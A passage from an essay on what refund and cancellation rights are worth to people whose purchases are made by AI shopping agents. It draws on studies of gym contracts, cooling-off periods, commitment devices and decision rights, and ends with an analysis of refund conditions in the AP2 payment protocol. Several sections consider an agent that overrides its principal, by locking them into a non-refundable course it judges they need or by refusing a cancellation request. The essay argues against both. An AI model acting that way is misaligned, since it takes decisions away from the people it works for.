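If the result carries over to shopping, the wording of an agent's question will affect the answer. "Free cancellation is about to expire on this room, shall I keep it?" encourages the traveller to save an option because it is about to disappear. "€170, or €200 if you want to be able to cancel" presents the same choice as a price. A yes to the first question is weaker evidence of what the traveller wants than the agent may assume.

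Return policies are a more ordinary way for buyers to keep the chance to change their minds. *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers. It separated five kinds of generosity: the time allowed, the money refunded, the effort required, the range of items covered, and whether the buyer got cash or only an exchange or credit. Overall, generous policies increased purchases more than they increased returns, as RetailWire reported. People evidently buy things they wouldn't buy if they couldn't return them, and they keep most of them.

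Return policies that covered more items, such as goods on sale, led to more returns, while policies that allowed more time led to fewer. In destinationCRM's *Return Policies Affect Consumer Behavior*, Freling suggested that this is because people who don't have to hurry grow attached to the product or forget about it. An agent comparing a 30-day return period with a 90-day one should prefer the 90-day period, provided that it also asks the principal about the product while there is still time to return it.

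Gym contracts come closer than a rise in purchases to showing what people pay for flexibility, because researchers could see what each person chose and what they did next. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses the records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs from 1997 to 2001. At two of the clubs, the standard monthly contract cost $85 a month and renewed automatically until the member cancelled. The annual contract cost $850, ten times the monthly fee, and ended automatically. Someone who stayed on the monthly contract for a year therefore paid $170 more for the freedom to leave early.

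A monthly contract is a good deal for anyone who leaves within ten months, and 89% of members started on one. Their choice is an imperfect measure of how much they valued flexibility, because many had an employer who paid part of the fee and some may have disliked paying for a year up front.

### How seldom buyers cancel

Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, asked American businesses how often customers use a three-day right to cancel. In 2010, research assistants telephoned 1,875 firms, mostly home improvement contractors with some gyms and debt managers, and 200 agreed to answer. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice, 35% said that nobody ever cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% of customers did. Only 3% said that at least 10% did.

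These are sellers' recollections, and nine in ten firms didn't take part. The firms that volunteered may also be the ones that treat customers well. But two 1981 surveys for the Federal Trade Commission found the same pattern in door-to-door sales. In one, executives reported that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days. In the other, which covered more than 1,400 consumers, none of those who had bought from a direct seller had used the right to cancel.

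The exercise rate is the share of people who would gain from cancelling who actually cancel, and it can be high even when few customers cancel. If 1% of customers cancel and only they have reason to, everyone who would benefit from the right uses it, but if 10% have reason to, nine in ten of them don't. Most surveys count cancellations without measuring how many people would have gained from cancelling.

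The 1981 consumer survey found only 28 dissatisfied buyers, and just seven of them had been unhappy before the product arrived. About 82% of buyers received their goods after the three-day cancellation period had passed, so hardly anyone both wanted to cancel and still could. Ignorance of the right doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since 43% of buyers mentioned it without prompting and another 41% said they knew of it when the interviewer brought it up, though some of them may have said so out of politeness.

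A cancellation period is worth very little if it ends before the buyer has learned anything about the purchase. EU law avoids this for goods by starting the 14-day period at delivery. But if a principal signs up today for an online course that begins in three weeks, the right to withdraw will expire before the first lesson. Before an agent pays for a right to reconsider, it should check when the principal will find out whether the purchase suits them.

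People use their rights more when they have the product. Sovern cites a figure that returns were almost 9% of American retail sales in 2012, and the mail-order clothing customers Anderson and colleagues studied returned a considerably larger share. Shop returns include unwanted gifts and some fraud, so the comparison is rough.

Customers use cancellation rights more when somebody mentions them. Among firms that never raised the right with customers, 53% said that nobody had ever cancelled, compared with 27% of firms that did raise it. Of the firms that mentioned the right, 43% had a cancellation rate of at least 1%, about twice the share among those that didn't. One seller didn't mention it because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Firms chose whether to mention the right, except where state law required it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But mentioning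 it plausibly does lead more people to cancel, because few read the paperwork.

In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison reports on an Australian study in which customers who had a cooling-off period didn't change their minds even when they judged the alternative to be better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. These people decided when asked directly, though having the right had done little for them. An agent can ask the same question with little effort, and it has less stake in the answer than the seller does.

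### Gym members and subscribers who keep paying

People can end a subscription at any time, but they do it late. In the gym records, monthly members' contracts ended an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit. For members who paid the full price themselves, that came to $187 in fees. One in five waited at least four months. Cancelling took a letter or a trip to the club, which DellaVigna and Malmendier value at less than $15 of the member's time. They calculated that someone who weighed that effort against the fees would put off cancelling for ten days at most.

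Even more strikingly, the people who had paid for the freedom to leave were slower to go. About 40% of annual members were still enrolled a little over a year after joining. Among otherwise similar monthly members the share was 17% higher, or nearly seven percentage points. The annual contract ended unless the member renewed it, while the monthly one continued unless the member did something. (By the 27th month the difference was too small to be sure of.)

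DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is overconfidence. Members expect to exercise more than they do, and when they stop going, they expect to cancel sooner than they do. In a survey at a Californian shopping mall, 48 gym-goers predicted an average of 9.5 visits for the following month, while the members in the New England records averaged about four. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups were different people. Forgetfulness could also explain the late cancellations, and pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings.

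In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied how many subscribers would leave if they had to decide. When a bank replaces a payment card, the subscriber usually has to give the service the new details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of continuing it. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services, all paid with cards that the bank replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month for two months around a card replacement.

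They then estimated how often subscribers actively decide whether to stay. In a model where people simply don't pay attention, the chance that a subscriber considers the question in a given month averages 18%, and ranges from about 4% to 50% across the services. At 18%, a person who stops wanting a €10 subscription will on average pay for four or five more months, or about €46, before noticing. This inattention raises the services' revenue by 87% on average. One service keeps its typical wavering subscriber for 14 months, but would keep them for only about 4 if everyone paid attention.

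The card data don't show whether people keep subscriptions because they forget about them or because cancelling is a nuisance. A second model, in which everyone is attentive but cancelling is a burden, fits nearly as well and gives an estimate of 120% for the extra revenue. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger factor. Some of the people who dropped out may also have wanted to stay. About a fifth of accounts that stopped paying for at least two months later resumed, but the models assume that everyone who leaves does so permanently. Even so, Strulov-Shlain concludes in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the paper, that many subscribers wouldn't sign up again if their subscription suddenly ended.

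European evidence is similar, though it also mostly concerns subscriptions. Einav and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the Danish competition authority, in which subscribers whose payment failed were 70% more likely to cancel. They also describe an experiment at a European newspaper that offered some readers a subscription that renewed automatically and others one that ended automatically. Fewer people signed up for the one that renewed, so readers partly foresaw that they would forget to cancel.

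Neither study measures how often Europeans use the 14-day right of withdrawal. This is hard to measure because a shop accepting a return seldom needs to know whether the buyer is relying on the law or on the shop's own return policy.

### What low use says about the worth of a right

A principal who has never returned anything may still find the right to return worth paying for, so an agent may be wrong to read that history as a preference. The evidence on cancellations suggests several other explanations, and Sovern adds a few from psychology.

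People value things more once they own them, which economists call the endowment effect. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers randomly gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90% of each group refused to swap. People also tend to defend decisions they have already made. Some feel that cancelling would be rude, and in the 1981 survey, 27% of the dissatisfied buyers who did nothing said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. Hoeppner (2012), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, likewise argues that buyers may not use a cooling-off right because they want to return a favour or stay consistent.

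An agent can do something about some of these reasons and not about others:

| Why the buyer doesn't cancel | What an agent can do |
|---|---|
| They are happy with the purchase | Nothing, and the right was worth little |
| The period ended before they could judge the purchase | Compare the deadline with the delivery or start date before buying |
| They didn't know about the right, or forgot it | Mention it once at purchase and again before the deadline |
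| Cancelling is a nuisance or embarrassing | Send the cancellation itself once the principal agrees |
| They plan to do it next week | Ask for a decision by a particular date |
| They have grown attached to the product | Probably nothing |

The reason a traveller rarely cancels makes a large difference to the hotel booking. Suppose the traveller's records show 50 refundable bookings and only one cancellation. An agent that takes this to mean a 2% chance of cancelling will value the right to a €200 refund at €3.90, after subtracting €5 for the trouble of cancelling, and book the non-refundable €170 room. But suppose the traveller's calendar shows that eight more of those trips fell through, and the traveller forgot to cancel and paid for an empty room each time. Plans then failed in 9 cases out of 50, or 18%. If the traveller always cancelled when plans failed, the right would be worth €35.10,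 which is more than the €30 discount.

The refundable room is the better choice only if the agent watches the cancellation deadline, because this traveller uses the right to cancel one time in nine when acting alone. Past behaviour without an agent will therefore usually understate what such a right could be worth with one.

Attachment is a harder case. Suppose a pair of boots pinches, and the principal would have valued them at €70 in a shop. After a week in the hallway, the principal values them at €95 and so keeps them rather than return them for €90 after costs. An economist could call this a bias or a change of taste. Either way, an agent that pressed the principal to return the boots would be acting on a valuation the principal no longer holds. It makes more sense for the agent to ask about a return early, before the principal becomes attached to the boots.

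A right can also protect people who never use it, so low use doesn't prove that it does nothing. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern pointed out that sellers may respond to cooling-off periods by offering better deals, so that fewer customers want to back out. A survey of cancellations can't distinguish this effect from a right that does nothing. Sovern's own survey gives some reason to doubt the effect, because a seller who loses fewer than one customer in a hundred has little to fear from the rule.

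The right to cancel may also duplicate what buyers would have had anyway. When law students at Yale studied a one-day cooling-off period in Connecticut in 1969, about 90% of the dealers who responded said they had let customers cancel before the law existed. If a shop is known to take everything back, an agent shouldn't give up much of a discount for a written right, although having the promise in writing is safer.

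### Liking what can't be changed

Gilbert and Ebert (2002) found in *Decisions and Revisions* that a right to reconsider can make people less happy. They offered 64 Harvard students a photography course. Each student took 12 pictures that meant something to them, printed two in a darkroom, and then had to give one print away.

Some students heard that the choice was final. Others could swap the prints during the next few days, and the experimenter promised to phone before sending the rejected print to England. Over the following days, students rated how much they preferred one print to the other. A separate group only predicted how much they would like their print.

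The students who could change their minds liked their prints less than those who couldn't. The forecasters expected no difference. In a second study, with art posters, people were again less satisfied when they could change their minds. Yet when Gilbert and Ebert asked people which arrangement they would prefer, most wanted to be able to change their minds, apparently without realising that this was likely to make them less satisfied.

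Gilbert and Ebert explain this with what they call the psychological immune system, the habit of finding the good in whatever one is stuck with. It starts working fully only when people cannot reverse their choice. A buyer who cannot return a tiny sports car comes to enjoy how snug it is, while one who can still return it keeps noticing the lack of legroom.

Later work supports the explanation. In three studies, Bullens and colleagues (2013, *Reversible decisions*) found that after a final decision, the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one came to mind more easily. When people could still reverse the decision, they thought more about what was wrong with their choice and what was attractive about the alternative. One of the researchers writes in a Leiden Psychology Blog post, *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy*, that several of the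 group's studies found people were less satisfied with reversible decisions.

That is encouraging, but the group was trying to explain the effect, not to independently repeat the photography study on a large sample. The original study was small. It divided students between two roles and two conditions, so each group had only about 16 students if the groups were equal.

Changing one's mind may itself bring disappointment. Science Norway describes research by Kirkebøen in which people who revised a choice felt worse for it even when the outcome was good. One suggested reason is that they had compared more alternatives and so had more to regret. People tend to be happier with a bottle of wine chosen from three than with the same bottle chosen from a hundred. An agent that keeps sending its principal better hotel offers after booking may save them some money but make them less happy with the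 hotel they have.

### Why happier buyers don't settle the matter

The photography study doesn't support the idea that an agent does the traveller a favour by booking the non-refundable room, mostly because of how the study was designed. An agent might reason that way if people like final choices better.

The effect depends on the students knowing that their choice was final, because people can't come to terms with a restriction they don't know about. A traveller whose agent books the €170 room without telling them it is non-refundable will assume they can cancel. They get none of the contentment that comes with a final decision, and they lose €170 if they can't make the trip.

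Before the students in the final condition chose, the experimenter also told them that they wouldn't be able to change their minds and invited them to take their time. Some of their later satisfaction may have come from choosing more carefully. An agent that picks the room itself and mentions the terms afterwards gives the traveller no chance to do that.

Both prints were also good, at least to the students who made them. Each student had taken the photographs and chosen which two to print, so neither outcome could be very bad. An agent, however, might buy a television that lags too much for games. The owner may learn to appreciate the picture quality, but the games will still lag, so being able to return the television is worth far more than feeling somewhat happier about keeping it. Finality is most likely to help when the options are close in quality and the main danger is fretting over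 the choice, as with two posters or two similar hotel rooms on a trip that is certain to happen.

The ratings also don't measure the benefit in money. In the earlier example, the traveller had a 17.2% chance of needing to cancel, the right was worth €33.54 and the discount was €30, so a gain in satisfaction worth €4 would be enough to justify the cheaper room. With a 40% chance of cancelling, the right is worth €78, and the satisfaction from a final booking would have to be worth at least €48. No study has measured this satisfaction for a hotel room booked a month ahead, which people may hardly think about until they pack.

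Even a solid finding about average satisfaction wouldn't give the agent permission to book the nonrefundable room. Most people in the poster study wanted to keep the option to change their minds, and a principal who says the same has given an instruction. The agent can tell them that people often end up happier with a final decision and that the nonrefundable room would save €30. If they still want the refundable room, the agent should book it.

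An agent that keeps a traveller's hotel booking refundable might still be able to provide some of the benefit of finality. It could say once that the traveller can cancel until the 12th, stop showing other hotels, and raise the subject again only if the calendar changes or the deadline is near. Nobody seems to have tested whether people settle into a choice when they can still reverse it but aren't repeatedly reminded of that. If they do, the traveller could have most of the peace of mind of a final booking and keep the option of a refund.

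## When people want finality, and when they want to keep the choice

Under the refund formula, a right to reconsider is never worth less than zero, yet some people would pay to give it up. Others would pay to make a decision themselves even if someone else would decide just as well. An agent can't detect either preference by counting how often its principal cancels.

### When more options are never worse

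Economists study these wishes through how people rank menus, which are sets of options to choose from later. Suppose the principal is considering a ten-week evening course in Spanish for €300. The menu is {finish, quit} if quitting brings a full refund, and {finish} if the course is non-refundable. Not signing up leaves the principal in the same position as quitting with a full refund, so its menu is {quit}.

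Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people for whom a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu inside it. If A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B", the axiom is

if B ⊆ A, then A ≽ B

Under this axiom, a person can strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Someone who already knew which option they would pick would have no reason for that preference. Kreps showed that people who satisfy the axiom and one further condition behave as if several futures were possible and they would choose the best option in each.

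Suppose the course costs €300 and finishing it is worth €350 to the principal, but there is a 20% chance that their employer moves them to the evening shift and they can't attend. The refundable course has an expected gain of 0.8 × €50, or €40. The non-refundable one has an expected loss of €20, because 0.8 × €50 − 0.2 × €300 = −€20. The refundable course is therefore a better choice than either the non-refundable one or staying at home.

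A principal can want to keep a choice open without being able to list the possible futures. Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies, and *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, built on that version. A traveller who wants free cancellation "just in case" may still be rational even if she can't say in case of what.

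### When more options can be worse

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) begins with someone who decides in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but knows they will crave a hamburger by noon. They may choose a vegetarian restaurant so that they can't order a hamburger. At a restaurant that serves both, they may still order the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger makes lunch less pleasant.

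Their key axiom, Set Betweenness, is

if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

In words, the combined menu is no better than the better of the two menus and no worse than the worse one. Together with three more standard axioms, this means that a menu is worth

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(y)]

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. Here u is what an option is worth when nothing else is available, and v is how strongly it tempts the person at the moment of choice. The person picks the option with the highest u + v. Resisting costs them the difference between the strongest temptation on the menu and the pull of the option they pick.

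If we ignore the evening shift, finishing the course has a u of €50 and no immediate pull. Quitting has a u of zero but, on a wet Tuesday in November, a pull of €30. The principal keeps going because 50 is more than 30, but resisting the pull costs €30, which leaves €20 of the gain. Without a refund, the course would have been worth the full €50, so this principal would pay up to €30 to remove a refund they would never have claimed.

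If the pull were €70, the principal would quit and gain nothing, so losing the refund would be worth €50 to them. (All this assumes that a principal who can't get the money back keeps attending, which is generous. The gym members who went on paying for two months after their last visit hadn't kept going.)

The same person can face both a possible change of shift and the temptation to quit. The table shows the average value of the course when that temptation is set at €30.

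| | 5% chance of an evening shift | 20% chance of an evening shift |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable | €32.50 | −€20 |
| Refundable, no temptation | €47.50 | €40 |
| Refundable, with temptation | €19 | €16 |

The tempted principal should switch to the refundable course once the chance of a new shift passes about 9%. At a 5% chance, the principal does better without the refund, which violates Kreps's axiom. At 20%, the refundable course is better than both the non-refundable one and not signing up, which violates Set Betweenness.

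Gul and Pesendorfer knew that their axiom excluded some plausible cases, such as random temptation, and accepted this to stay close to the standard model. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that it excludes too much. Their earlier paper allows for both the wish for finality and the wish to keep the choice, which seems right for shoppers.

An agent could badly misread this principal from their booking history. Someone who struggled through every course they started and someone who was never tempted to stop would both have zero cancellations. The first might want the non-refundable course, but the second has no reason to choose it unless it comes with a discount.

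### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

Field experiments show that some people choose to restrict themselves. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment in which a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 clients a savings account that barred withdrawals until they reached a date or target amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned nothing extra for giving up access to their money. Even so, 202 of them (28%) opened one.

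A year later, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among people offered the account, including those who declined it, than in a control group. The difference was only about $8 a person, and half of the accounts never received a second deposit. A third group got the same visit and encouragement to save, but no lock. Its average savings weren't clearly different from those of the group offered the lock, although people offered the lock were about six percentage points more likely to increase their savings by at least a fifth.

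Clients who used the account seem to have liked it. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached the date the client chose, and in 109 of them the client rolled the savings over instead of withdrawing them. Self-control may not be the only reason, because a locked account also protects money from a spouse or a cousin who asks for a loan.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher commitment at the same bank. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11%) signed up. By the end, the average signer had about $11 at stake, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months.

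Giné and colleagues tested people again at twelve months, at short notice and with no money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an improvement of more than a third. The deposit may not explain all of this effect, because most signers also got weekly visits from a deposit collector. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much the visits contributed. Giné and colleagues' paper also discloses that two of the three researchers had ties to stickK.com, a website that offers commitment contracts.

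The contract helped on average, but 66% of the people who signed it failed and lost their deposit. *When Commitment Fails* describes a later Philippine trial in which clients chose their own penalty for missing a savings instalment. Average savings rose a lot, but more than half of the clients defaulted and paid the penalty. People who want to bind themselves are evidently not very good at judging how strict a commitment they can keep.

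Most people declined to bind themselves. Although the bank's representatives went to clients' homes and workplaces to offer the locked account, 72% turned it down, and 89% of the smokers turned down their offer. Take-up can be much higher. Giné and colleagues cite a study in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their coursework. People who decline may not need a commitment, may fear an emergency, or may overrate their willpower. An agent can't tell which, so it should assume that its principal doesn't want to be bound unless the principal says otherwise.

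### What people pay to have the last word

Many people, on the other hand, value making a decision themselves more than the results justify. This is hard to prove, because someone who refuses to hand over a decision may just expect to decide better. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) separates the two motives.

The experiment paired participants whose interests differed. One of them had the right to choose a project for both and to decide how much to spend on making it succeed. That person could keep the right or hand it to their partner. Before learning how hard the partner would try, the holder stated the lowest partner effort at which they would hand it over. At exactly that level, the holder should be indifferent between keeping the right and giving it away.

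Keeping the decision and giving it away are both gambles, with known chances of success and known payoffs for both people. In a second part, participants saw the same gambles with no decision attached and stated the smallest sum they would accept instead of each one. If they cared only about outcomes, they should have named the same sum for both gambles.

A large majority of participants put a higher price on the gamble from handing the decision over than on the gamble from keeping it. Suppose a participant prices the first at 117 and the second at 100. They were earlier indifferent between handing the decision over and keeping it, so having the decision must have been worth 17 to them. The average premium in the experiment was about 17%.

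Adding 17% to the value of every refund would be a mistake, because participants in the experiment made a decision with a partner whose interests conflicted with theirs, and nobody has measured the premium for hotel cancellations. But even a small premium can change the better choice when the sums are close. For the forgetful traveller in Lyon, the right to cancel was worth €26.83, slightly less than the €30 discount. If that traveller would pay €4 just to know the decision is still theirs, the flexible room is the better choice.

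Whether freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake is a separate question. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, lists five conditions that should hold if it is, and argues that together they lead to a paradox. One concerns options that no rational person would want. If the hotel in Lyon also offered the same non-refundable room at €190, the traveller would have one more option but no more freedom worth having. An agent doesn't need to settle this question, because it can treat its principal's enjoyment of having the last word as a preference like any other.

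### Which purchases people will leave to an agent

Surveys about AI shopping suggest that people are more willing to let AI search for products than decide what to buy. In Gartner's January survey, 31% of US consumers would let AI narrow down their choice of household supplies, and 28% their choice of personal electronics, far more than would let it make the decision. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), 56% would let an agent search and compare products, but fewer than four in ten would give it access to their saved payment details.

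Europeans are also reluctant to let AI spend their money. The identity company Signicat surveyed 4,050 adults in nine countries, as 商傳媒 reported in *歐洲最新調查* (2026). While 65% welcomed AI's help with finding product information or filling in forms, 69% wouldn't let it make payments on their behalf. Only 19% trusted it with cheap purchases and 8% with expensive ones.

The surveys differ on which purchases people would delegate. Household supplies ranked highest in Gartner's survey. But Sopra Steria's *Agentic AI could assist €310 billion worth of European e-commerce transactions* (2026) found that 45% would delegate purchases of electronics, and only 16% would for healthcare and groceries. It surveyed 8,400 people in eight European countries. Part of the difference may come from how respondents understood "delegate". In Sopra Steria's *From click to agent*, 94% of consumers say they would rather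 approve each transaction, so many of the 45% presumably have in mind an agent that compares laptops and then asks for approval to buy one.

None of this shows that people value deciding for its own sake. Someone who insists on approving every purchase may only expect the agent to get it wrong, which is sensible at the moment. In an Accenture survey covered by Chain Store Age, 31% said that one successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, provided they had protections such as an instant override. Better agents should therefore persuade some of the doubters, but not people who want to choose their own hotel because they like choosing.

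### Dworkin's case against more choice

An agent that always buys the refundable version to be safe assumes that an extra option can't hurt. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin attacked the usual defence of this assumption in *Is more choice better than less?* (1982). That defence, as set out in Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, is that nobody has to use the extra option, so you are better off if you want it and no worse off if you don't.

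Dworkin objects that having an option changes a person's situation even if they never use it. Choosing takes time and can cause worry. Once people can choose, others can hold them responsible for their choice and pressure them to choose differently. The option may also weaken their bargaining position or tempt them.

A traveller with a refundable ticket to a family wedding, for example, has no good answer if their boss asks whether they could work that weekend, and if they cancel, their family will know they could have come. With a non-refundable ticket, they can tell the boss it is too late. The refund formula leaves out both problems, though avoiding either could easily be worth more than €30 to the traveller.

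Dworkin's essay ends by arguing that being recognised as someone capable of making choices matters in itself, rather than the number of options. On this view, a person can hand over many small decisions, or give up the option to change their mind, without losing anything essential. But someone who gives up that option for them without asking fails to recognise them as the one who decides.

### Binding yourself and being bound by an agent

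Two principals can therefore end up with the same non-refundable Spanish course and have different complaints. One told the agent, "Book the one I can't get out of, or I'll be gone by week three." The other asked for a Spanish course, and the agent saw three abandoned courses in their email and decided that they needed a push. The first principal chose to give up the option of backing out, while the agent made that choice for the second.

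The agent might well be right about the second principal, since abandoning three courses is decent evidence that they will abandon a fourth. But they may have left those courses because of a new baby, a bad teacher and a burst pipe, in which case they need the option of a refund.

The commitment experiments don't support the agent's plan either. Participants could accept or refuse the restriction, and Ashraf and colleagues warn against using their results to predict the effect of a compulsory scheme such as a state pension. Most of the smokers who volunteered for a commitment still failed to quit, so we have little reason to expect better from people who never asked for one. The agent also couldn't rely on people's tendency to like what they can't change, since this principal may not know that the course is final.

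The agent has to book something, and booking the refundable course without asking also makes a choice for the principal, which can cost them a discount. But the principal can still decide to stay in the course or ask the agent to swap it for a non-refundable one, whereas a principal with a non-refundable course can't regain the right to a refund. The case for booking the refundable course by default is weaker when the principal has said something like "use your judgement, I don't want to hear about it". They have then chosen to let the agent choose, though that permission may not extend to giving up the refund.

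### "Do not let me cancel"

The distinction is harder to apply when the principal asks for the restriction and later changes their mind. Suppose they book the refundable course in September and tell the agent, "Do not let me cancel, whatever I say." The school gives refunds until the end of week four. In week three, they write, "Cancel the Spanish course."

If the agent cancels at once, the September instruction serves no purpose, because the principal gave it expecting to write this message. If the agent refuses, it uses a two-month-old instruction to override what the principal now says they want.

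Economic theory doesn't settle which wish should count. In the older tradition that Gul and Pesendorfer trace to Strotz in 1955, the person's preferences change between September and November, so the agent would have to side with one self or the other. In Gul and Pesendorfer's own model, preferences don't change. The principal still thinks in November that finishing is better, and would be glad if quitting were impossible. The agent would receive the same message in either case.

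Odysseus could safely tell his crew to ignore him because he knew what he was going to hear and that the ship would soon be past it. A principal who signs up for a course in September doesn't know what will change by November. They might, for example, have just moved to the evening shift.

In the course example, refusing the principal's request gains them €50 if they are merely tempted and loses them €300 if they really can't attend, so refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of a real obstacle is below about 14%. That chance was 5% in September, but the request itself is evidence of an obstacle. If the principal is certain to ask when the shift changes, and asks out of temptation three times in ten when it doesn't, a request means a real obstacle about 15% of the time, so a flat refusal is slightly the wrong choice.

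The agent can do much better by asking whether anything has changed. The Philippine bank let clients withdraw their locked savings early if they had a hospital bill, a death certificate or proof that they had moved away, and in the first six months nobody did. An agent could likewise ask in September which reasons should count and when the instruction should expire. It shouldn't demand documents, but it could reasonably remind the principal of the instruction and ask whether the evening shift is the reason for the change or they simply feel differently in November.

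If the principal says it is just November but they still want to quit, the agent should remind them why they gave the instruction, wait a day or two, and then cancel if they ask again. It has to cancel before the end of week four, because after that the delay becomes a refusal that costs €300. A principal can usually withdraw an instruction to an agent, even after promising not to, and can always write to the school directly.

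This makes the instruction much weaker than the principal intended, but weak commitments can still work. Ashraf and colleagues describe a US retirement plan whose members agreed in advance to save part of their future pay rises. They could leave by filling in a form, yet most stayed, and their savings rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. Having to ask twice and wait two days might be enough to keep many people from abandoning their plans on a bad day.

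A principal who wants a binding commitment should get it from the school. In September, the agent can explain that it will cancel if the principal insists, whereas the non-refundable course would commit them and may well be cheaper. If the principal chooses the non-refundable course after hearing what an evening shift would cost them, the agent should book it.

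## How current AI agents and payment protocols handle refund terms

Suppose the traveller in Lyon does think about refunds and tells the agent to book only a room they can cancel. At the moment, the agent usually has to keep track of this instruction itself while it fills in the hotel's web form. If it fails to do so and books the €170 rate, nothing stops the booking. The hotel never learned of the condition, and the traveller's only proof of it is a message in a chat.

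Several companies are building payment protocols to close this gap. These shared message formats put the principal's conditions into a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy. The shop receives the mandate with the order, and its software can reject an order that breaks a condition. This helps the traveller only if the mandate has a field for refund conditions and the shop publishes its refund terms in a form that software can check.

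### The refund field in AP2's first version

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Under its first version, a user who wanted an agent to buy something in their absence signed an Intent Mandate, typically with a key stored on their device. This mandate could include refundability as a criterion, along with product categories, the agent's summary of the request and an expiry time. A separate Cart Mandate, for purchases the user approved in person, could include refund conditions.

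In the worked example that AP2 gave developers, a user asks for "some cool red shoes in my size". The mandate lets the agent choose the shop and the model and buy without asking again. It also sets a field called "required_refundability" to true, which makes it very clear that the user wants to be able to get a refund.

In the rest of the example, the shop's signed cart lists "Cool Shoes Max" at $120 with no refund terms. A refund period of 30 (presumably days) appears only in the payment record, which the buyer's side puts together. The shop therefore never signs a promise to refund anything, even though the user demands a refundable purchase.

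The field's name was also spelled inconsistently. Google's Python code used "requires_refundability", with an s. An independent AP2 library, docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, uses the same spelling and, according to a comment in its tests, silently ignores the one without the s. A developer who copied the red-shoes example into a program built on this library would therefore lose the refund condition without getting an error message. The library also stores a refund period for every item as a plain number but accepts a cart that gives none, so it apparently fills in a number that the shop never stated.

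Probably nobody has lost money this way, because version 0.1 was an alpha release and its roadmap deferred purchases made in the user's absence. But a lost condition looks exactly like one the user never set, so the traveller would find out only when trying to cancel.

### What the user signs in version 0.2

Version 0.2 of AP2 dropped the Intent and Cart Mandates. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes their replacements, a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate lists conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed one covers a single finished order. Google has since handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, whose working groups will continue to develop it.

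A user who is present sees the finished order and approves the closed mandates directly. For a user who is absent, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a longer procedure:

1. The agent drafts the conditions, and a trusted screen shows them to the user. This screen has to run on ordinary, predictable code and not on a language model, so that the agent can't misdescribe what the user is approving.
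2. The user approves the open mandates and signs them. In one variant, the company that provides the agent signs after getting the user's consent.
3. The agent finds a product, and the shop sends back a signed order with the price.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends the shop the Checkout Mandate in both its open and closed forms.
5. The shop's software checks the order against each condition and refuses it if one fails.

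A user who will be absent at the time of purchase approves conditions in advance, and the agent later signs the purchase. This approval covers the order's refund terms only if one of the conditions mentions them.

None of AP2's standard conditions covers refund terms. The *Checkout Mandate* defines two conditions, which limit the shops and the items. The *Payment Mandate* defines eight more, covering details such as the price range, total budget, payee, card and payment date. The yes-or-no refund field from the red-shoes example has no direct replacement.

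A determined user can still require a refund, most directly through a new type of condition. Anyone can define one by giving it a name, a format and a rule for checking it, for example "the buyer can cancel for a full refund until the 12th". But AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a shop to treat a condition as failed if its software doesn't recognise it. The agent can then ask the user to approve the order in person.

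An unknown condition now blocks the purchase, which is much safer than ignoring it, as the old library did. But until hotels adopt the same refund condition, a traveller who insists on one can hardly let an agent book unattended, and developers will be tempted to leave the condition out so that orders go through.

The standard conditions also allow a workaround. If the hotel lists its two rates as separate items, the traveller can sign a mandate that accepts only the flexible one. This works when somebody has already found the room, but not for "any room near the station". (Another trick is to set a minimum price, which the Payment Mandate allows. A minimum of €171 would keep the agent away from the €170 rate, and also from a refundable room at €150.)

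The shop has to see a refund condition to check it, so it learns that the customer won't accept a non-refundable offer. In AP2's procedure, the shop has already signed the price by then, so it can't charge more for this order, but it could remember the condition and charge more for the next one.

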